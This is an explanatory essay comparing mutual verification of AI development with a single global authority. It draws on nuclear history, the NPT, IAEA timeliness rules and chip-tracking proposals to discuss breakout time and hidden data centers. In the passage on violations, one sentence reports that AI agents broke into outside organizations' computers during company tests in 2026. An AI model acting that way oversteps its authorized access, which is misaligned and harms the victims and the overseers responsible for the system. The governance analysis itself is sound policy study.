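# Mutual verification of AI development as an alternative to a single global authority

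## The question, and the case made against inspection in 1946

Mutual verification of AI development is a proposed form of arms control. States or companies that build advanced AI and do not trust one another would agree on limits, inspect one another continuously, and punish whoever breaks the limits. The main alternative is to put the dangerous part of AI under a single global body. Both proposals respond to the possibility that several parties will become able to build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Each party would have a reason to rush and neglect safety, for fear that another will get there first. Supporters of the two proposals disagree about whether rivals can hold one another to limits or only an authority over all of them can.

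A *single authority* is one body that owns, runs or commands the dangerous activity everywhere, so no rival programs remain to inspect. An agency that ran every large AI data center on Earth would be a single authority even if it had no say over taxes or armies.

A *singleton*, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a larger concept: a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this agency as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic or dictatorship would qualify, and so would a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favor one another and can monitor compliance, so a strict enough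 treaty among rivals might be a singleton too.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races that many independent powers cannot end by themselves. The main risk is that the singleton is bad. When a single state ruins itself today, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and other countries offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no competitors, and its people would have nowhere to go. Permanence is part of a good singleton's appeal, but it would be the worst feature of a bad one, and Bostrom adds that good enough surveillance might let a bad singleton last forever.

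In a *mutual verification regime*, the rivals remain separate, check one another's compliance with agreed limits, and respond to violations themselves, with or without a joint technical staff. They have to guard against *breakout*, in which one party leaves or breaks the agreement, openly or secretly, to reach the forbidden capability before the others can stop it. An arrangement of either sort is *durable* if it holds for as long as the danger lasts, through changes of government and technology. A treaty that works perfectly for ten years and then lapses is not durable if the danger remains.

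### Why the proposals concentrate on chips

Inspectors need something physical to count, and in AI the best candidate is the computer chip. Building a modern AI model takes algorithms, data and computing capacity, or *compute*. People can copy algorithms and data or carry them in their heads, but advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a hopeful case for inspection on this basis, but only for AI development that uses very large amounts of compute, and chip-based checks cannot deal with every important risk. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, chips appear as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium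 that states use to make bombs.

*Training* is the process that produces a model. Software feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or practice problems and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand such chips working together would need about three months. This is why large training runs happen in data centers, which are buildings full of closely linked chips, and why proposals for control so often target these runs.

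Running a finished model to answer questions is called *inference*. The weights no longer change at this stage. Inference is much easier to scatter and hide than training, because one copy of a model may need only a handful of chips and anyone who has the weights file can copy it. But training and inference overlap. The same chips do both, some systems give better answers when they use more compute on each one, and developers use the output of running models to train the next ones. A rule that covers only training would therefore miss part of the danger.

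### The argument against relying on inspection

The United States government faced the choice between inspection and ownership once before, over atomic energy. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how to control it internationally, and the committee turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and the other three were industrial executives. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

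Like most people, the consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection. This was difficult because peaceful and military work on atomic energy follow the same course for most of the way. For example, the plutonium made in a reactor can be used in power stations or in bombs. If a treaty bans bombs but leaves reactors in national hands, a lawful program differs from an unlawful one mainly in what its owner intends to do with the plutonium, and other nations have only the owner's word for that.

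This puts pressure on every party, including the honest ones. Each nation knows that its neighbor could turn a power program into a weapons program and strike without warning. That suspicion alone gives it a motive to start a secret program of its own. The consultants thought this fear would produce violations even if every nation signed in good faith.

To calm that fear, inspectors would need some control at every stage from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that 300 inspectors would be needed for one diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium from the common form. Inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Industrial secrets would leak. The consultants expected Americans to resent all this as much as anyone, and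 they expected some officials to obstruct or bribe inspectors, or be accused of it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also gave reasons to doubt that an agency that only carried out inspections could stay competent. Able scientists would not want a career in auditing and suspicion, so the agency would fall behind the people it was policing. Inspectors cannot search intelligently for a device if they have never heard of its working principle.

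Money and organization could ease some of these problems, but the consultants based their conclusion on rivalry, which they called the "fatal defect" of plans to outlaw the bomb and inspect for compliance. They all agreed that no degree of technical skill would make inspection adequate so long as competing nations carried on the dangerous work.

### Ownership as the remedy

If rivalry in the dangerous work defeats inspection, one remedy is to take that work out of national hands. The consultants proposed giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that produced bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Nations could still carry out safer activities under license, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and science,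 and running small research reactors and some power reactors.

The cleverest part of the scheme is that any mine outside the authority's control is itself a violation, because only the authority may mine lawfully. Under a system of inspected national mines, an inspector who finds a mine must still find out where the ore is going. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an unauthorized mine a "red light", meaning that other nations need not wait for proof that anyone will misuse the product. The consultants still called inspection vital, but its task in this design is small. They believed that a secret program running all the way from mine to bomb would be too vast to hide.

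The authority would also do its own development work, which was meant to address the worry about competence. Its engineers would know the field at least as well as any evader, and development work would attract better people than police work could.

The plan's boundary between safe and dangerous reactors depended on "denaturing", the idea of contaminating bomb material so that it would still work as fuel but not as an explosive. That reliance looks weak, or at least strange, in hindsight. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a nation diverting the fuel of one denatured power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Bernard Baruch, who took the American plan to the United Nations, played down denaturing within three months, and a quarter of a century later nobody had shown that it worked in practice.

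The other feature is that the authority could not have defended its plants by force against the country in which they stood, as the consultants admitted. A United Nations guard would be little more than a token, so they proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles across nations. If a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would have the same. The best-known plan for central control of a dangerous technology thus relied, in the last resort, on a balance among sovereign states. The Atomic Development Authority would have been a single authority but not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it could not have prevented threats to its own existence.

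### Six tests for any system

Before recommending ownership, the consultants wrote down what any adequate system would have to achieve. In plain words, the criteria in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* are these:

1. The system must reduce enforcement to a manageable size.
2. It must give clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act, alone or together.
3. If it fails, or if relations between the powers collapse, a nation that relied on it must still be about as secure as any other.
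4. It must promote the beneficial uses of the technology and the growth of knowledge, and not merely suppress.
5. It must be able to cope with new dangers as the field develops, which means that its scope must be able to grow or shrink.
6. It must involve international action and keep rivalry between nations in the dangerous work to a minimum.

Nothing in the list depends on uranium, and it is a fair standard for AI, with one reservation. The requirement to minimize rivalry favors ownership from the start. Mutual verification can only restrain rival programs, so it will never meet this requirement as well as a scheme that abolishes them. The requirement for safety after failure favors mutual verification, because defenders of a single authority must explain what happens if someone captures it or it goes wrong. Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton applies here to narrower bodies as well.

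### What governments built instead

Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He had added a clause that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko responded by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, leaving each state to police itself. The commission adopted the principles of the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Goldschmidt (1986), who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, recounts these events in *A forerunner of the NPT?* and reports that the first Soviet reactor had started up six days before the vote.

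Much of the dispute was about which step should come first. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to open itself to outsiders before giving up its own bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the American bombs gone before it opened anything. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union also saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look no fairer to that country's rivals.

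In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system closer to the inspection the consultants had first imagined. Nations would keep their mines and reactors, and an international commission would visit them periodically, check the accounts and stocks, and investigate suspected violations. The Western majority rejected the proposal in April 1948 by nine votes to two, and Goldschmidt helped write its reasons. The majority thought it completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all nations would be prevented from making them.

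Twenty years later, governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on much the same lines as the Soviet offer. By early 1986, Goldschmidt observes, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had done what he and his colleagues had called unrealistic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects these countries under tight limits. According to an IAEA account, inspectors normally check installations only at strategic points agreed with the state, the rules cap the inspection effort, and the agency receives only the minimum information it needs.

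So inspection of national programs proved possible, though its record has been mixed. But the treaty is weak evidence against the consultants on the point they cared about most, because the countries that accepted inspection under it had agreed to do without the bomb. The two great rivals of 1946 both built it, and by the time Goldschmidt wrote they held tens of thousands of weapons between them.

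### What would have to be different about AI

Most of the differences that critics raise between AI and nuclear technology make AI look harder to inspect than uranium. Hatz lists them: AI is useful across the whole economy, it is digital and difficult to detect, private companies do much of the work, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. The 1946 conclusion also holds for AI unless other facts outweigh these differences.

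The most important question is whether a violation can be obvious without one body owning everything. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed reserving dangerous work to an international body, so that the same work by anyone else would be a clear violation. Banning the work for everyone would make violations just as clear. If no party may carry out a training run above some amount of compute, any such run is a violation, whatever its purpose, and rivals can adopt this rule without creating an authority to own their data centers. The drawback is that the ban also rules out the benefits of large runs, and allowing some of them for approved purposes would again require judging purposes.

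Such a rule also depends on compute being as reliable a sign of danger as uranium was for bombs. Barnard and colleagues relied on the finding that no other natural material could take uranium's place, and they conceded that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protection would be vastly more difficult. Their confidence came from physics, whereas the need for large numbers of advanced chips comes from the current state of engineering and shrinks as methods improve.

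There is also less time to detect a violation. The consultants estimated that turning diverted reactor fuel into weapons would take two or three years, but the operator of a data center can move chips from a permitted job to a forbidden one by loading different software. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

AI inspection may need fewer people and be less intrusive than inspection of atomic energy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes that states require chips with built-in verification mechanisms, which could do some of the work that the 300 inspectors would have done by hand. It concludes that substantial preparation would reduce each foreseeable difficulty to a level that some nuclear inspection system had managed. The objection about ignorant inspectors is also weaker for a mutual regime, because it applied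 to an agency with no laboratories of its own. The parties sending inspectors would be building the same systems themselves, so they would know what to look for unless one party pulled far ahead of the others.

The remaining problem is rivalry, which no chip design removes. The consultants held that fear would drive even honest parties into secret programs. They would be wrong about AI only if each party was confident enough of detecting violations in time that it could wait for evidence, and preferred shared restraint to a race it might win. Boudreaux and colleagues, again in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. They see no similar basis for AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Goldschmidt was more pessimistic. He thought that no system would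 stop a major state from using such a technology for war once it believed its existence depended on doing so, and he applied this to both the American plan for ownership and the Soviet plan for inspection.

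## Deciding what the regime must detect, and how soon

Rivals can safely wait for evidence of cheating only if it will reach them while they can still act on it. How hard it is to get evidence in time depends on what they have agreed, because an act that breaks one agreement may be allowed under another. Proposed AI agreements fall into roughly three kinds: a requirement to give notice of large training runs, a cap on the size of training runs, and a halt that also restricts research.

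### Notice, a cap or a halt

An agreement to give notice is the mildest of these. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a version between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. A large run would break the agreement only if its owner had hidden it or kept the monitors away. Companies and data center operators would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did, and a joint technical office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access where the two did not match. Both countries would keep building more powerful AI, with less fear of being surprised.

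Daley thinks this bargain makes sense only if neither side expects a short lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A country that believed it was about to gain one would have no reason to warn its rival.

A cap forbids any training run above some size, declared or not. Inspectors no longer have to match each large run against a declaration, but they must also make sure that several smaller sites are not combining their chips on one forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheats to try this. Without a ban, large runs would probably stay in a few large data centers, but a ban gives people a reason to spread a run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

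The most demanding proposal is a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, wrote a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want nobody to build it until somebody knows how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. The main limits are these:

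- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 operations need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Any group of linked chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared site under monitoring.

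These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times what the draft would allow. The draft describes its numbers as guesses that need further study. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

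The draft restricts research because a limit on compute alone would still let AI improve through better methods. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training on scattered machines, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is not restricted.

The three bargains also differ in how much an undetected violation harms the honest side. Under a notice agreement, the honest side has kept its own program going and may be able to catch up, but under a cap or a halt it has held back, perhaps for years, and may never catch up. Inspectors therefore have more to find under a stricter agreement, and a missed violation does more harm.

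### Violations and the traces they leave

Inspectors have the best chance of detecting violations that involve bulky objects, such as undeclared chips or large undeclared sites. Chips are manufactured and sold, so a large hoard should leave gaps in production and sales records. The MIRI draft estimates that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. It calls the 1,000 case uncertain and predicts that finding sites will become quite difficult below 100.

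Forbidden work at a declared site is harder to detect. From the outside, a data center training a banned model may look much like one answering customers' questions. The clearest differences are in the traffic between chips and the contents of their memory. Inspectors need access to both, and the owner will worry that they will see other information too.

Banned research may leave almost no physical trace. A few people with ordinary computers could look for a new approach to AI, so inspectors would have to watch people more than machines.

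The theft of a model is harder to detect than the theft of plutonium. An auditor can find a shortfall in a plutonium store, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy may go undetected until somebody runs it. A limit on training does not constrain the thief, who has not trained anything. The MIRI draft would limit further training of existing models, but it acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using weights that developers have already published.

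Finally, an AI system may do something dangerous that no government ordered, as AI agents did in 2026 when they broke into outside organizations' computers during company tests. The victims may find plenty of digital evidence, but it may not show whether a government was behind the attack, and a guilty government could blame its software. A workable rule would have to hold states responsible for the AI systems on their territory, whatever the states intended. The MIRI draft takes this approach to training. It treats any unauthorized development beyond its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the owner's intent. The consultants of 1946 took the same approach to unauthorized mines.

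### The timing condition

*Breakout time* runs from the start of a violation to the point at which nobody can usefully answer it. Before it runs out, the other parties have to detect the violation, establish the facts well enough to act on them, and respond. An adequate regime therefore has to satisfy this condition:

time to detect + time to establish the facts + time to respond < breakout time

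*Warning time* is the breakout time left after detection. It has to be long enough for both the fact-finding and the response.

The time available for detection can be short. Suppose, for illustration, that the regime forbids the run of 10^26 operations described earlier, and that breakout is complete when the run ends. At the same speed per H100 as before, a cheat with N chips needs 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × N) seconds. That is 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, with 100,000 chips, and about 290 days with 10,000.

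If inspectors visit at fixed intervals and every visit would expose the run, a sensible cheat starts just after they leave. The time to detect is then the whole interval between visits.

| Chips in the secret cluster | Length of the run | Warning time with monthly visits | Warning time with yearly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | none | none |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 260 days | none |
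| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 7.8 years | 6.9 years |

Monthly visits can come about a day too late to catch the largest run, and yearly visits are too infrequent even for a cluster of 10,000 chips. The same formula gives the largest secret cluster that a given visit schedule can catch in time. If fact-finding and response together took 60 days, monthly visits would be enough for clusters of up to about 32,000 chips, and yearly visits for clusters of up to about 6,800.

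Sixty days may be optimistic. Under the MIRI draft, a country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council can order a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site at short notice, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The inspection might therefore not begin until six days after the complaint, even if the council decides instantly. The council must also be unanimous, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Both would still have their own intelligence services, but this looks like a serious weakness in a treaty whose main purpose is to make those two countries keep their commitments.

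The example also makes other assumptions that favor inspectors. The MIRI draft assumes that a cheat would use less precise arithmetic, which lets an H100 perform about 10^15 useful operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips would finish in about 12 days. Falling compute needs would shorten the time further, and a model might become dangerous before its training ends. But the cheat has to gather the chips first, and if inspectors notice the stockpile, they may have warning before training starts.

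The end of the training run is a reasonable deadline for detection, because a finished model is easy to copy. If a regime finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. He concludes that monitoring has to operate during training. The MIRI draft likewise calls for continuous monitoring at declared sites, so detection could come too late mainly at undeclared sites.

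The parties can also lengthen the breakout time by setting the legal limit well below the level they fear. If the danger begins at 10^26 operations and the limit is 10^24, a cluster of 100,000 chips crosses the limit after about seven hours but needs 29 days to reach the dangerous level. Inspectors who notice the run when it crosses the limit still have nearly a month to respond. The MIRI draft sets its limit low partly to leave such a margin, although nobody knows where the dangerous level is.

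Another way is to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty may leave breakout times too short because it keeps existing chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They still chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce it.

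### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to decide how large a theft of nuclear material matters and how quickly its inspectors must notice one. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In an AI agreement, a compute threshold would similarly define how large a violation matters.

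Under the agency's timeliness goal, inspectors also have to check a facility often enough to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity in one go. The required frequency depends on the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Detection time should roughly match conversion time, according to the guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A longer detection time may be acceptable in a country where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared material.

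Two features of this system would carry over well. The agency assumes that a state already has a secret workshop, has tested its methods, and has the non-nuclear parts of the bomb ready. An AI regime should assume that a cheat already has the code, the data and the staff. The agency also looks for *protracted diversion*, in which a state removes material a little at a time. A developer could similarly hide small pieces of a forbidden run among months of permitted work.

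AI development differs from nuclear weapons development in how scale affects speed. Doubling a developer's chips cuts the time for a training run by about half, whereas doubling a state's plutonium lets it make more bombs but does not halve the time to its first one. So an AI regime cannot use one detection deadline for all sites, and the largest clusters need the closest watch. The IAEA's yearly routines would be too slow for them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the agency draws its conclusions about a country roughly once a year. The secret cluster of 10,000 chips in the example above could start and finish its run between two such conclusions.

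### How much detection is enough

No inspection system catches everything. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, offered the Senate a more practical standard for verifying a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit of it.

Nitze's standard adds a judgment about significance to the timing condition. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference between countries that had thousands of warheads, so inspectors could miss them without disaster. The MIRI draft leaves much less room for error with AI, because it holds that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. On that view, a single large illegal training run would be significant, though a small one might not be.

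People who agree on this standard can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Experts agreed on the technical side in 1958, but according to the National Academies, the negotiators were soon far apart on how inspections would work. Time reported a Western proposal for at least twelve visits a year in Russia. By March 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson, the Americans had lowered their demand to ten and then to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not accept more than three.

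Science probably could not have settled whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. If there were 70 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random, three visits would give them about a 4 percent chance of checking the site of any one secret test, and seven would give them a 10 percent chance. Inspectors could improve those odds by choosing well, but the arithmetic gives no reason to call 10 percent adequate and 4 percent inadequate. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records a dispute within the Kennedy administration about how many inspections were necessary. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests.

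Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, *The Politics of Verification*. In his summary, technical evidence limits what people can plausibly claim about cheating, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some of them exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, but nobody was sure how easily a cheat could dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Opponents of a test ban assumed that it would be easy and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

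*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) examines the 1982–1990 negotiations over two treaties that limited the size of nuclear explosions. The talks produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but they also showed how people could misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda.

An AI agreement would give opponents at least as much to dispute. They could ask how small an undeclared run inspectors must be able to find, or when several runs at different companies count as one. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and negotiators could argue about that number just as earlier negotiators argued about seven. But monthly visits would be too slow to stop a run that takes 29 days, whatever compromise governments reached.

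Parties to an AI agreement could limit these arguments by settling three things before anyone is under suspicion: the size of training run to be detected, the required probability of detecting it, and the number of days allowed. The IAEA can set targets in a similar form, as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a given period. Daley wants the two sides to test monitoring systems against agreed methods of cheating, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. He wants this to make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal comes close. His main precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter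 cycles.

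## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centers

Inspectors would struggle to detect a forbidden training run by a deadline without knowing where the chips are, so a mutual verification regime would start by counting them. Each party declares its AI chips and the sites that hold them, and its rivals compare the declaration with records of how many chips companies have made and sold. The rivals then track every new chip from the factory to a declared site and search for older chips that the declaration left out.

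Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for undeclared data centers is the weakest part of the verification procedure. (GPUs are the type of chip that most AI developers use.) They compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals mostly cover chips already under monitoring and include less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they can monitor only the compute that owners choose to declare.

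### Declarations and sales records

A useful declaration would give the model, serial number, owner and address of every chip. Governments have many ways to track down chips on their own territory, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats gathering most of them into monitored sites as feasible. It is harder to convince the other side that nobody has kept any chips back.

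Inspectors can check a declared site by matching the serial numbers on its chips against the list. IAEA inspectors compare nuclear plants with their design plans, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks to make sure that a data center has no hidden rooms of undeclared chips. But inspectors can't learn about chips at other sites from these visits, so they also need to know how many chips exist.

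The most useful public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's AI chips and data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten used its estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

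These "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents rather than individual devices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes one million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of the world total, which puts the total near 20 million. Computing capacity is also a better measure than the number of devices for a regime concerned with training runs.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the missing million chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cheat would more likely spread the chips over many buildings than hide them all in one place. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center by computing capacity in Epoch AI's listing, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment alone.

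In another respect the limit may be too low, because investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its ownership figures come mainly from company earnings statements, analysts and news reports, and do not cover which country the chips are in. A company that had bought 500,000 chips could declare 450,000 and use the rest secretly with its government's help. Inspectors would notice the shortfall and demand an explanation, but they would still have to find the other 50,000.

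Small errors in the count also matter. One percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks at the speed assumed earlier. In April 2026 Epoch corrected a mistake in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, about the number that Koopmanschap and Barten suspect are missing. Public estimates show roughly how large the problem is, but a regime would need the manufacturers' shipping records for each chip.

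### What smuggling shows about sales records

American export controls are a real-world test of how well investigators can follow chips through sales records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

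Epoch reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the smuggling cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central guess was that investigators had detected a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, which gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated the number of Chinese dealers and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, although both have wide margins.

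One case closely resembles the check that treaty inspectors would make. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar mismatch in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

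Records like these can show that chips were diverted, but often too late to stop it. Epoch considers detecting smuggled chips easier than intercepting them because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about earlier shipments. Learning about those shipments later makes the chip count more accurate but doesn't help inspectors meet a deadline.

A treaty might do better than export controls have. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the smugglers have had to hide from only one of the two governments. Under a treaty, both governments would promise to report what they bought. But a government that decided to cheat would have far better means of hiding chips than a private dealer.

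### Why new chips are easier to follow than old ones

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that delivers data fast enough for these chips.

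Monitors at a small number of plants could therefore follow every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging, and then to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten would also bar transfers outside the regime by default and stop production at any factory that monitors could not track. Monitors could check their figures against other parts of the supply chain. For example, a factory that secretly finished 50,000 extra chips would need memory for them, so memory makers' shipments should exceed what the declared chips could use.

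Inspectors at a chip factory could also use its floor area and number of lithography machines to work out the most chips it could produce, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. If the parties have agreed to build tracking devices into new chips, inspectors could sample chips partway through production to check for the devices.

Watching TSMC is not enough, because China has its own AI chips, Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that runs on them. The site has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but inspectors would also need access to the plants that make those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about secret factories, because they think a plant for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today and will probably remain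 so for some years.

Older chips left the factory before anyone was tracking them. They have no built-in tracking, and many passed through server assemblers and resellers before reaching a data center. But if tracking new chips works, inspectors only have to search for chips that were already in circulation when the agreement began.

The date when tracking starts therefore matters a great deal. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. In three months, one supplier shipped about a tenth of the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. Every quarter without tracking adds to the chips that someone could hide. After tracking starts, the hidden stock would shrink as a share of the world's compute, but it could still carry out the same forbidden run.

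### Searching for the sites

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to find undeclared data centers or forbidden training, and they group them by the cooperation that each requires:

- A state can use five of them without its rival's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the host country's permission.
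- Location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden use need new features in the chips themselves, so they do little to find existing chips unless someone retrofits them.

The table compares methods that could help find a hidden site. The entries on size assume that the owner has made no special effort to conceal the site.

| Method | Size of site it can find | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Reliable above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s | None |
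| Aircraft and drones | Somewhat smaller, because the images are sharper | Permission to fly over the area |
| Electricity records | A 10 MW load stands out, but many factories have one too | Help from the utility, or espionage |
| Financial, customs and supplier records | Depends on the size of the purchases, not of the building | Help from banks, sellers and customs offices |
| Whistleblowers and other human sources | Any size, but fewer people know about a small site | A safe way to make contact |
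| Challenge inspections | Any size, once inspectors know where to look | Consent, which a treaty can require in advance |

Analysts identify data centers in satellite images mainly by the equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the signs that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's researchers can also estimate a site's computing capacity from the number and size of its cooling fans.

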